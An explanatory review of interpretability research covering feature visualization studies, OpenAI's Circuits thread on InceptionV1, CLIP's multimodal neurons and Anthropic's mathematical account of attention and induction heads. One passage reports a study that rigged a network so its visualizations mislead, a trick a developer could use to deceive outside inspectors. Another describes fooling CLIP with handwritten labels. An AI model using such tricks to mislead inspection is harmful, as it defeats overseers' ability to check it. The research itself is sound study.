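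The Tübingen task also has a flaw: participants can rule out whichever photograph resembles the weakly activating examples without knowing what the feature is. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated a later version of the task but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information. Participants should have scored 50%, the level of chance, but 62 people scored 60.0% on the network ResNet-50, and 46 people scored 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

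The scores of 82% and 92% may therefore somewhat overstate understanding. The advantage of photographs is probably real, because Borowski and colleagues also tried the task with a single strongly activating image and no weak ones to rule out, and scores were still higher with photographs, at 73% compared with about 65%.

### When the pictures mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) whether a visualization necessarily reflects what a neuron does. Several of them had worked on the Tübingen experiments, and two were at Google DeepMind by then.

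The researchers first altered InceptionV1 to make its feature visualizations misleading. They connected a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts to a new unit, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. The classifier blocks the doughnut signal when the input is a photograph and the feather signal when it is synthetic. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in every practical use, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut. With a small change, the researchers could make it show the Mona Lisa. When they altered the whole final layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they used a different method to give all 512 units of one layer nearly the same visualization, with no loss of accuracy.

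A developer could in principle use such tricks to deceive an outside inspector who relied on feature visualization alone. The authors thought this might rarely be plausible. They used the tricks mainly to show that a unit can process synthetic images and photographs differently, which led them to check whether the same happens in ordinary networks.

For this check they used the final layer of an unmodified InceptionV1, where each unit's correct meaning is known. They compared the activations that a visualization of, for example, "cat" produced in each earlier layer with those that cat photographs produced. A score of 1 means the two were as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they were no more similar than photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes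 a synthetic cat largely differently from a real one, although both activate the cat unit.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This claim is stronger than the check supports for hidden neurons, since the check examined only the 2017 method and only final-layer units. But the result is hard to dismiss, because the 2017 article described detectors for patterns and parts of objects in the middle layers, and a faithful picture of a cat should activate some of the same detectors as a photograph of one.

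Feature visualizations also tend to produce much higher activations than any photograph. Bladon and Bent (2026) found this in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, using a model that predicts human brain activity. In a face-selective brain region, the predicted response to their optimised images was about four times as high as the response to a photograph of a face. They described such images as exaggerated stimuli, not typical examples. The images were still informative, because they recovered the known progression from simple to complex features across the visual areas.

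Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit, which the "car" neuron illustrates. If its two inputs, wheels and windows, run from 0 to 1, its activation is highest when both are 1, at 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.6 = 0.9, and is 0 when both are 0. A second neuron with weights of 0.36 and 0.54 and no bias has the same maximum and minimum at the same inputs, so a perfect visualization would show wheels and windows for both neurons. But with windows and no wheels, the original neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.54, more than half its maximum. The visualization therefore can't show whether a neuron needs both parts or responds to either one.

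The theorem extends this to neural networks in general. Knowing a function's highest and lowest points, however accurately, does not guarantee even a rough prediction of its values elsewhere. Visualizations may still often be right in practice, since the theorem only rules out a guarantee. The authors recommended using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always together with other evidence such as photographs. The 2017 article had already said that feature visualization alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding.

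### Newer networks

The 2018 paper described InceptionV1's neurons as unusually meaningful, and feature visualization has worked less well on later designs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) found that both the 2017 technique and a 2023 successor, MACO, produced repetitive, hard-to-read images on ResNet-50 and large vision transformers.

Their alternative uses real photographs that activate the neuron. Rather than maximising the neuron's activation, it adjusts a new image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of the photographs, counting only the activations that matter to the neuron. The results are easier to recognise, although they still fail on complicated spatial arrangements. They also depend on the choice of photographs, which loses some of the independence from photographs that the 2017 authors valued. *A Distributional View for Visual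 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes a related objection to the older constraints, that hand-designed rules can introduce biases from outside the network, and proposes using an image-generating model instead.

Colin and colleagues also asked participants to click on a feature in a new photograph, a task they could not solve by ruling out a wrong photograph. Participants first saw a synthetic visualization of the feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it and heatmaps of where it appeared. Another group described the feature in words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering six vision transformers. To avoid polysemantic neurons, they used features that a separate program had extracted from combinations of neurons.

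On a scale where 50 is chance, participants scored 86 for a conventional classifier and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of similar size. The models' performance on other tasks did not predict these scores. All participants saw photographs and synthetic images together, so the results don't show how much the synthetic images helped. Participants' confidence was an unreliable guide to these scores. Those who wrote descriptions were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score on the clicking task.

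## The Circuits thread: reverse-engineering one vision network in public

A feature visualization gives some idea of what a neuron detects, but to learn how the network detects it, a researcher has to read the weights. On 10 March 2020, a team at OpenAI began the Circuits thread, a series of short Distill articles that tried to do this for InceptionV1. The network has about 10,000 distinct neurons, which the thread's introduction called a large number but one that a group effort could manage. The team planned to work out what each neuron did and how it connected to the others.

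Each article would cover a single circuit or a small family of neurons, a topic too narrow for an ordinary machine-learning paper. Anyone could join the project's public Slack channel, propose an article or ask for a small project to start on. People who had already written for the thread decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor would settle any disagreement. Experts in other fields could add comments, as was usual for a Distill thread.

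### Three claims and a warning from biology

The opening essay, *Zoom In*, made three claims. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand them. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can understand too. The third, known as universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even networks that do different tasks. Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but his third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought their own claims were worth stating strongly even if one turned out to be just as wrong.

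The team's evidence for features came from thousands of hours of studying neurons, and "Zoom In" presented three examples. Curve detectors respond to curved lines. High-low frequency detectors, which the team had not expected to find, respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. A dog-head detector in a later layer responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces. "Zoom In" defined a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, although a single neuron was often enough to represent one.

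The essay also traced three circuits, for curves, dog heads and cars. The dog-head circuit spans four layers. Separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing heads and inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The researchers were surprised that training had produced this structure rather than a simpler detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

They had only a few examples of universality, and described this evidence as "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several other image classifiers, including AlexNet and residual networks, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

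### Reading the weights of a car detector

The car detector mentioned earlier, neuron 447 in layer 4c, is a good example of how the team read weights. A neuron in a convolutional network is connected to a small patch of the previous layer, with a separate weight for each input at each position in the patch. If the patch is five positions wide and five high, the neuron has 25 weights for the wheel detector, 25 for the window detector, and 25 for each of the other inputs.

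In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explained how to reduce this to something a person can look at. The weights between two layers form a table with four dimensions: horizontal position, vertical position, input neuron and output neuron. The researcher picks one output neuron, here the car detector, and then the inputs with the largest weights to it. The weights from each of those inputs form a flat grid of numbers, which a program can draw in one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones. Next to each grid the researcher puts a feature visualization of the input, to show what that neuron responds to.

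For the car detector, the grid for wheels has its positive weights at the bottom and the grid for windows has them at the top. A version with only three positions, one above the other, and invented numbers makes the effect clear:

| Position in the patch | Weight for windows | Weight for wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Top | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Let the bias be −1.2, and let each input be 1 where its feature is present and 0 elsewhere. An upright car has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so the activation is 1.0 + 1.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. For an upside-down car, the total is −0.5 − 0.5 − 1.2 = −2.2, so the activation is 0. Wheels at the bottom with no windows give 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the activation is also 0.

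A reader of this table can also predict what editing the weights would do. Swapping the two columns would turn the neuron into a detector of upside-down cars. *Zoom In* described a plan to test its account of the dog-head circuit by editing weights like this, but the thread ended without an article on that test.

Voss and colleagues checked the real car detector in another way. For each position in the patch, they combined all the inputs according to their weights and made a single picture of the result. The pictures showed window-like features above wheel-like ones.

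Real weights are harder to read than the table suggests. Many layers of InceptionV1 compress their inputs into a small number of channels, which tend to be polysemantic. The researchers bypassed these channels by multiplying the weights on either side, which ignores one ReLU. Across more layers, this shortcut can be badly misleading. For example, some neurons that detect the boundaries of objects respond to fine texture on either side of the boundary. Fine texture at a given position excites the neuron in some images and inhibits it in others, so the multiplied weights cancel to almost nothing even though the texture strongly influences the neuron.

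The car circuit also produced the thread's best-known puzzle. InceptionV1 has a neuron in layer 4c dedicated to detecting cars, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still tell whether a car or a dog was present, as long as the two rarely appear in the same place. They hoped to find a way to "unfold" such neurons into separate features.

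### The evidence that curve detectors detect curves

Most researchers agreed that vision networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted reports of neurons that detect ears or cars. Curves lie between the two and are easy to draw, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) made them the main test case in *Curve Detectors*. They studied ten neurons in layer 3b, each of which responds most to curves at one orientation.

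*Zoom In* had outlined seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Feature visualizations always produced curves, even when the program pushed the images to differ from one another. Responses to photographs also supported this. Neuron 379 responded most strongly to clear curves at its preferred orientation and more weakly to curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Its activation was near zero for straight lines, and curves more than 45 degrees off inhibited it most.

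Many of the photographs that activated neuron 379 most strongly were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The researchers used attribution to find which inputs from the previous layer had driven it, and the pictures they made from the results showed curves.

The team also rotated photographs that activated one of the ten neurons. As that neuron's activation fell, the neuron for the next orientation became more active, and together the ten covered most of the circle. Drawings allowed more exact tests. A plain drawn curve could produce an activation up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and colour made little difference. However, the detectors are fragile, because tiny changes to a drawing sometimes altered the activation dramatically.

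The other three arguments rely on circuits. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation are positive along the line of a curve, so the later neuron responds to a short piece of curve at each point. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. In the next layer, the neurons that use curve detectors are the expected ones, such as detectors of circles and spirals. The last argument is that a person could write the weights by hand.

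Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by eye, without seeing how strongly each had activated neuron 379. When the neuron activated strongly, the image reliably contained a curve. But the neuron is active in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images that Cammarata labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all. When the team weighted images by how much activation they contributed, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total activation.

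Cammarata and colleagues attributed the remainder to noisy images and labelling errors. After labelling hundreds of images, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of curves and could no longer judge the faint ones. The attribution pictures showed subtle curves in many images that Cammarata had marked as having none. This explanation may well be right, but 45% is a large share to attribute to these causes, and the researchers used their own visualization method to overrule their own labels. The tests with drawn curves are more convincing because nobody has to judge what a drawing contains.

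### Weights written by hand

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built curve detectors without training. They set the weights of a new network by hand to carry out the method they had read from InceptionV1's weights. When they showed both networks the same drawn curves in a range of sizes and orientations, the handmade neurons responded much like the trained ones.

This is probably the strongest evidence in the thread, since a team that had misread the weights would have been unlikely to build something that worked. It shows that the method the team described is enough to detect curves. It is harder to rule out that the trained neurons also do something else. *Zoom In* acknowledged that the curve detectors have many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand, and these might affect how the neurons respond to photographs but not to drawings.

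The work was also slow, and the curve family took months instead of the week the team had expected. Cammarata and colleagues wrote that most neurons don't need this much attention, because a feature visualization and a set of photographs usually reveal a neuron's main function in seconds. They said they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. If other neurons are as easy, this kind of inspection could cover a whole network quickly, but only at a much lower standard of proof.

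### From single neurons to whole layers

Another article sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families, such as curve, colour-contrast and fur detectors. The authors had spent only a few minutes on some of these neurons, and they described some families as categories of convenience.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that many neurons belong to families, in which each member is a copy of one basic detector, rotated, mirrored, resized or tuned to another colour. The weights follow the same pattern, so a researcher who understands one member of a family largely understands the rest. The researchers tested this by training a new network in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified photographs very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it developed families of curve, boundary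 and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1. The researchers counted this as a successful prediction, which is reasonable, although people had to judge by eye which families matched.

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) studied 15 neurons in layer 3a that respond where fine texture meets a smooth area, such as where a hummingbird's feathers meet a blurred background. Using a standard factorization of the weights, they found the same two components behind all 15 neurons, one for fine texture and one for smoothness, in different spatial arrangements. They also found that eight of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors help to detect boundaries, so the detectors seem to provide one of several clues that an object has ended.

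The last two articles were about larger patterns. InceptionV1 splits most of its layers into parallel branches that cannot share information until they rejoin. *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) reported that all 30 curve-related neurons in layer 3b were in one branch, which holds only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. Voss and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰. The true odds are probably less extreme, because rotated copies of one detector are likely to end up together, but chance is still a poor explanation. A better alternative is that this branch processes larger patches of the image than the others, which might suit curves. Voss and colleagues answered that the matching branch one layer earlier specialises in colour and has no curve detectors.

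Schubert found the other pattern by accident and took it for a bug. The weights in the last convolutional layer of many classifiers form horizontal stripes. In *Weight Banding* (2021), Petrov, Voss and colleagues trained networks on photographs rotated by 90 degrees, and the stripes became vertical. They also removed a step near the end of the network that averages each channel over the whole image, which discards information about position. The stripes disappeared from InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not from VGG19. They concluded that the stripes are probably a way for the network to keep track of height in the picture before the averaging step. The experiments are unusually clear for this field because each one changes a single thing and looks for a specific effect.

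### Neurons in CLIP that respond to pictures and words

In March 2021, much of the same team published a separate Distill paper on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from images paired with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons that respond to an idea in several forms. OpenAI's announcement of the same name gives the example of a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider", and the comic-book character in costume or in a drawing.

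OpenAI compared its artificial neurons with human brain cells, including one that responded to the actress Halle Berry. Kahn (2021), in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains*, wrote in Fortune that the discovery might also have implications for the study of human brains. The resemblance is striking, but two systems can respond to the same things through different computations.

The methods came partly from the work on InceptionV1. Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images to estimate what activated the neurons for particular world regions, Donald Trump and mental health. Gabriel Goh discovered neurons for emotions, and Cammarata then found that more complex emotions break down into simpler ones.

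The paper's practical result was that anyone with a pen and paper could make CLIP misclassify an object. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that the model was learning to read. When the team found that it used written words to classify images, Radford suggested trying to fool it with text, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that this worked. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* gives the example of an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note, which CLIP classified as an iPod. According to OpenAI, the weakness came from training on images and text together. As with the noodles and baseballs in the activation atlases, the researchers used what they had learned about the model to correctly predict a mistake.

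### Who accepted the invitation

The OpenAI team led all nine articles in the Circuits thread, which ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Distill lists nine authors for the thread, seven of them from that team. The other two, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, contributed to one article, *Visualizing Weights*, for which they wrote a version of the code in PyTorch, a widely used programming library.

The thread also published one comment by outside experts, a response to *Branch Specialization* by Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh. They wrote that many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental instructions, so it was striking that similar specialisation had emerged in these networks without any. They suggested damaging selected neurons in a network to imitate the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. The comment raised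 several questions but was mostly enthusiastic, and the thread never published a sustained criticism of its own methods.

The Slack channel had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* appeared and more than 600 by January 2021. Members read drafts of most of the articles. Other scientists also influenced the research directly. In 2019 Brian Wandell pressed the team to use tuning curves, which show how a neuron's response changes with the stimulus, and these became one of its main tests. Brice Ménard urged the researchers to look for structures larger than circuits, which led to the article on branches.

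The open invitation therefore attracted readers and advisers, but almost no authors. *Zoom In* had mentioned that a channel member, Stefan Sietzen, was taking many of the ideas further and would write for the thread, but no such article appeared. The amount of work involved is a likely reason. An experienced team spent months on ten neurons, using software and computing infrastructure that OpenAI's engineers had built for the purpose, while a volunteer would have had to do the work in spare time. The thread also had little time to attract more authors, because Distill suspended publication three months after the last article.

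### Chosen examples and human judgement

The team sometimes chose examples for clarity, so a sceptic could say that it showed only the neurons that made sense. In the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues stated that they had picked curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing to make the circuit as simple as possible. But the overview of the first five layers included every neuron, and readers could click on any of them to see its strongest connections. This answers the objection well for the early layers. The team never gave the same treatment to the later layers, where polysemantic neurons are a greater problem.

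The researchers also chose which weights to look at, usually the largest. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues admitted that they did not know how much of the explanation lay in the many small weights they left out. They hoped that networks with fewer connections might help. OpenAI researchers later took up this idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training language models in which most weights are zero. They could draw a complete circuit in these models for a simple task, such as closing a quotation. But such models are inefficient to train, and attempts to use them to explain ordinary models are still preliminary.

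Nearly every step involved human judgement, from naming a neuron to deciding which features belong together. Cammarata and colleagues used neuron 406 in layer 4a as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. Photographs show that it detects the rims of cups and pans from an angle, but without them it looks like a curve detector with odd secondary responses. *Zoom In* argued that the proper safeguard is to make claims that an experiment could prove wrong, as natural science does. The team did this well for curves and weight banding, but for most other neurons it offered only a name and some pictures.

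Polysemantic neurons had blocked much of the project, and later researchers returned to InceptionV1 with a new tool, the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to separate a layer's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that some neurons the original team could not interpret help to represent understandable features. It also reports curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron search had missed. These results support the claim that features are directions and suggest that the early work relied too heavily on single neurons. Superposition still makes weights hard to interpret, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits website, treats it as a central obstacle even in a very small model.

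### Do other networks learn the same features?

*Zoom In* set a high standard for proving universality. Researchers would have to characterise the same features properly in several networks and then show that similar weights connect them. Correlated activations between two neurons would not be enough, because one might detect fur and the other a dog's body.

The article on high-low frequency detectors came closest to this. Schubert and colleagues found the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. When they factorized the weights in three other networks, they again found one component for fine texture and one for smoothness. This is fairly good evidence, but it covers only one simple family of neurons, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. The team studying curve detectors planned a third article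 comparing them across models, but it did not appear in the thread.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) made a much larger comparison, covering 162 trained networks. The researchers scored how far the dimensions that one network uses to represent objects recur in the others. Random noise scored 0.030 and untrained networks 0.047, so hardly any of what trained networks share comes from their design or from the images alone. Trained networks that shared more with the others were better at predicting activity in a part of the brain that recognises objects, with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.06 among untrained networks. The study supports universality for broad representations of objects, but it did not compare circuits.

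Networks may also represent similar things without giving each one its own neuron. Robinson (2025) found that individual neurons were more specialised than random mixtures of neurons in some vision models but not in others. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that superposition can hide similarities between networks, in which case comparing single neurons would underestimate how much the networks share.

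The question is still open for language models. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) calls universality a conjecture that researchers have only recently had the tools to test rigorously. Comparing circuits is difficult even when the task is very simple. Dutta and Gurevych (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for copying a sequence of text, which contained common words in some cases and rare ones in others. The circuits differed in structure but did the same job. So although similar weights in two networks are some evidence of a shared method, different weights do not show that the methods differ.

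## Anthropic's mathematical account of small transformers

The nine articles of the Circuits thread were all about image-processing networks. Language models have attention heads, which InceptionV1 lacks, so researchers had to rethink the thread's methods before applying them to text. Elhage and colleagues began this work in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Anthropic published in December 2021. Chris Olah led the project and drafted the paper. The team trained very small transformers, with at most two layers, and tried to work out their whole calculation from the weights.

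### Tokens and the residual stream

Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) explained the work with the unfinished sentence "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor", which a good model should continue with "Smith".

The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in most of the paper's models). Each layer then uses these lists to compute a result for every position and adds it to the list there. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final "Doctor" into a score, called a logit, for each of about 50,000 tokens that might come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

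The residual stream does no processing itself, so the paper describes it as a communication channel between layers. A late layer can read what a much earlier one added. A researcher can see how strongly two layers are connected by multiplying the weights the first uses to write by the weights the second uses to read. Layers can also keep information separate by using different directions in the 768-dimensional space.

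Large models have little spare room in this channel. A full transformer alternates attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which consist of ordinary neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to one. The team saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading information and writing its negative, which cancels it.

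### Where a head reads and what it copies

Attention heads are the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Programmers normally write all the heads in a layer as one large calculation because that runs faster. Elhage and colleagues rewrote this calculation as a sum of separate heads, each adding its own output to the residual stream. The result is exactly the same, but this form splits each head into two parts that a researcher can study separately.

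The formulas use these weights:

| Weights | What they do | Size in most of the models |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | Turn a token into its embedding | 768 × 50,000 |
| W_Q | Turn the stream at the current position into a "query" | 64 × 768 |
| W_K | Turn the stream at a possible source into a "key" | 64 × 768 |
| W_V | Extract the information to be moved, the "value" | 64 × 768 |
| W_O | Write that information back into the stream | 768 × 64 |
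| W_U | Turn the final stream into logits | 50,000 × 768 |

Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i, written as a column of numbers. The head compares the query at position i with the key at position j by multiplying them together:

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The raised T turns columns into rows, so that the product is a single number. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

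Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The sum runs over position i and every earlier position m. Aᵢⱼ is the share of the head's attention at position i that goes to position j. This first part, the QK circuit, determines where the information comes from.

The second part, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

Here hᵢ is the head's output at position i. Suppose that at the final "Doctor" a head's score for "Smith" is 4 and its score for each of the other seven tokens is 0. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, "Smith" receives 54.6 / 61.6 of the attention, or 89%. The other tokens get less than 2% each, so the head's output comes almost entirely from applying W_OV to the vector for "Smith".

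To justify treating the two parts separately, Elhage and colleagues imagined running the model once to record every attention share, then running it again with those shares held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. This means the model only multiplies and adds, so every contribution to the logits can be calculated separately.

### Expanding a one-layer model into paths

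A model with no layers gives a baseline. It turns the current token into an embedding and the embedding directly into logits, so its output is W_U W_E applied to that token. It has no access to earlier tokens, so it can at best learn bigrams, which are patterns of which token usually follows which. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Now add one layer of attention heads, without an MLP layer. Let tⱼ be a list of 50,000 numbers with a 1 in the place of the token at position j and 0 everywhere else. The logits at position i are

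logitsᵢ = W_U (W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼʰ W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ)

where h labels the heads. Multiplying out the brackets gives

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼʰ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ

This step is called path expansion, because each term follows one route from a token to the output. The first term follows the direct route, which bypasses the heads and supplies bigrams. Each other term passes through one head and brings in information from one position. The researchers said that most of their mathematics was not new, and that an earlier paper by Dong and colleagues had derived the same sum of paths. Their contribution was to use it to read weights.

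The expansion solves the problem that Olah had illustrated with the line of code y = x + 5, which is hard to interpret without knowing what the variables stand for. W_OV on its own connects unnamed quantities, but W_U W_OV W_E connects tokens to tokens. This product is a table of how much each token a head might attend to raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. Similarly, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the attention score between every pair of tokens.

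If the first table in the running example has a value of 5 for the effect of "Smith" on itself, the head adds 0.89 × 5, or about 4.4, to the logit of "Smith". This multiplies the odds of that word by about 84. Elhage and colleagues call a pattern like "Smith … Doctor Smith" a skip-trigram, because it links three tokens and skips the text between the first and the second.

Searching the tables for large values turned up many skip-trigrams. Some make sense only with background knowledge. One head attends from a "K" back to "Israel" and raises the logit of "nes", the next part of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Others reflect how the model splits text into tokens. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space, but at the start of a paragraph it becomes "R" and "alph". From a lone "R", some heads attend back to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

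The formula also predicts a particular kind of mistake. One table links the source to the current token and the other links the source to the next token, but no table links all three. A head that attends to "keep" to make both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The researchers often found such errors in the weights, although they chose the printed examples partly because they were interesting. They did not measure how much the errors harm the model's predictions.

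A one-layer model is not quite a list of independent skip-trigrams, however. The attention shares must add up to 1, so one word can switch off a skip-trigram that involves other words. If another word in the sentence had a score of 6 instead of 0, the share for "Smith" would fall from 89% to 12%, and the skip-trigram would almost stop working. The paper mentions this dependence in a footnote, but its main text reads as if the tables fully described the model.

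### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

Each of these tables has about 2.5 billion entries, far too many for anyone to read. The team wanted a short summary, at least for copying, where attending to a token raises the logit of that same token. They used eigenvalues. If M is a table and v is a list of numbers for which

M v = λ v

then v is an eigenvector of M and the number λ is its eigenvalue. Applying the table to v changes its scale but not its proportions.

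Suppose the vocabulary has only two names, "Smith" and "Jones", and a head makes each name raise its own logit by 2 and the other's by 1. The table of these effects turns the eigenvector (1, 1) into (3, 3), so its eigenvalue is 3. The other eigenvector, (1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 1. Both eigenvalues are positive, as expected for a head that copies. If the head lowered the logits by the same amounts instead, both would be negative.

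A random table should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, and the largest entries also indicated that these heads were mostly copying. The products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the researchers could rearrange the multiplication and work with a 64-by-64 table instead of building the huge ones.

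The eigenvalue test for copying can be wrong. A two-token table with the rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues of 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the tokens' effects on their own logits, so positive eigenvalues show only that a head copies on average. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" acknowledged this and treated the test as strong evidence, not proof. It also noted that some heads in slightly larger models copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verbs, though whether that counts as copying is debatable.

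"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also qualified its claim to understand the one-layer model. It compared this understanding to that of a person who knows exactly how a query to a large database works but could never hold all the entries in mind.

### An induction head, token by token

*Quanta Magazine* next replaced the name in the sentence with an invented one: "Doctor Gigamuru went to the store because Doctor". A one-layer model fails because it has learned no association between "Gigamuru" and anything else. A two-layer model can get the right answer with an induction head, a kind of attention head that Olah discovered.

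It needs help from a head in the first layer that always attends to the previous token. At every position, this first head writes a record of the preceding word into the residual stream. The second-layer head then compares its query, which comes from the final "Doctor", with those records. The scores here are invented:

| Position | Token | Previous token, recorded by the first layer | Second layer's score from the final "Doctor" |
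|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor | (start of text) | 0 |
| 2 | Gigamuru | Doctor | 6 |
| 3 | went | Gigamuru | 0 |
| 4 | to | went | 0 |
| 5 | the | to | 0 |
| 6 | store | the | 0 |
| 7 | because | store | 0 |
| 8 | Doctor | because | 0 |

Only position 2 has "Doctor" as its previous token, and with a score of 6 it receives 98% of the attention. The OV circuit of the second head then copies the token at that position and raises the logit of "Gigamuru", which doesn't require the model to have learned anything about the name. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

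A single layer could not do this because, without the records, the key at each position describes only the token there. A head that searched for "Doctor" would find the first "Doctor" and copy it. The first-layer head in effect shifts the keys along by one, so the same search finds the next word.

The shift is visible in the formula. After the first layer, the stream at position j contains the embedding of its own token and, from the previous-token head, W_OVᵖʳᵉᵛ W_E tⱼ₋₁. Putting this into the second head's attention score gives a term

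tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OVᵖʳᵉᵛ W_E) tⱼ₋₁

in which W_QK belongs to the induction head. The table in brackets compares the current token with the token before the source. If it gives high scores to identical tokens, the head does what the example describes. For the final "Doctor" and "Gigamuru", i is 8 and j is 2, so the term compares token 8 with token 1, and both are "Doctor".

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output feeds into the second head's keys. In Q-composition it feeds into the queries, and in V-composition into the values. With V-composition, the second head passes on information that the first has already moved, so the pair works like an extra head with its own attention pattern. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token can together fetch information from two tokens back.

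An induction head can also use Q-composition instead of K-composition, as Callum McDougall describes in *Induction heads*, an illustrated guide from January 2023. A first-layer head at the final "Doctor" finds the earlier "Doctor" and copies its position number, 1. A second-layer head uses that number to attend to position 2. McDougall writes that such heads seem to form less easily. Anthropic's models could not use this method because they did not store position numbers in the residual stream.

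### Testing the explanation

The researchers first tested the induction heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Nothing the model had learned about English could help it with such text. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier copy, as the explanation predicts.

The researchers then checked whether the induction heads worked as they had explained. The explanation requires positive eigenvalues in two matrices, one that matches identical tokens in the QK circuit and one that copies tokens in the OV circuit. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. The check looked circular because the researchers had picked out these heads for their high K-composition. They argued, I think fairly, that two heads can be strongly connected without the eigenvalues being positive.

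The researchers also measured how much V-composition mattered. They ran the model once and saved its attention shares, then ran it several more times with those shares fixed. In the first of these later runs they blocked every head's output, and in the next ones they let information pass through one head, then two. The change in prediction error between runs shows how much paths of each length contribute. Paths through two heads added little in this model, although the researchers suspected such paths matter more in larger ones.

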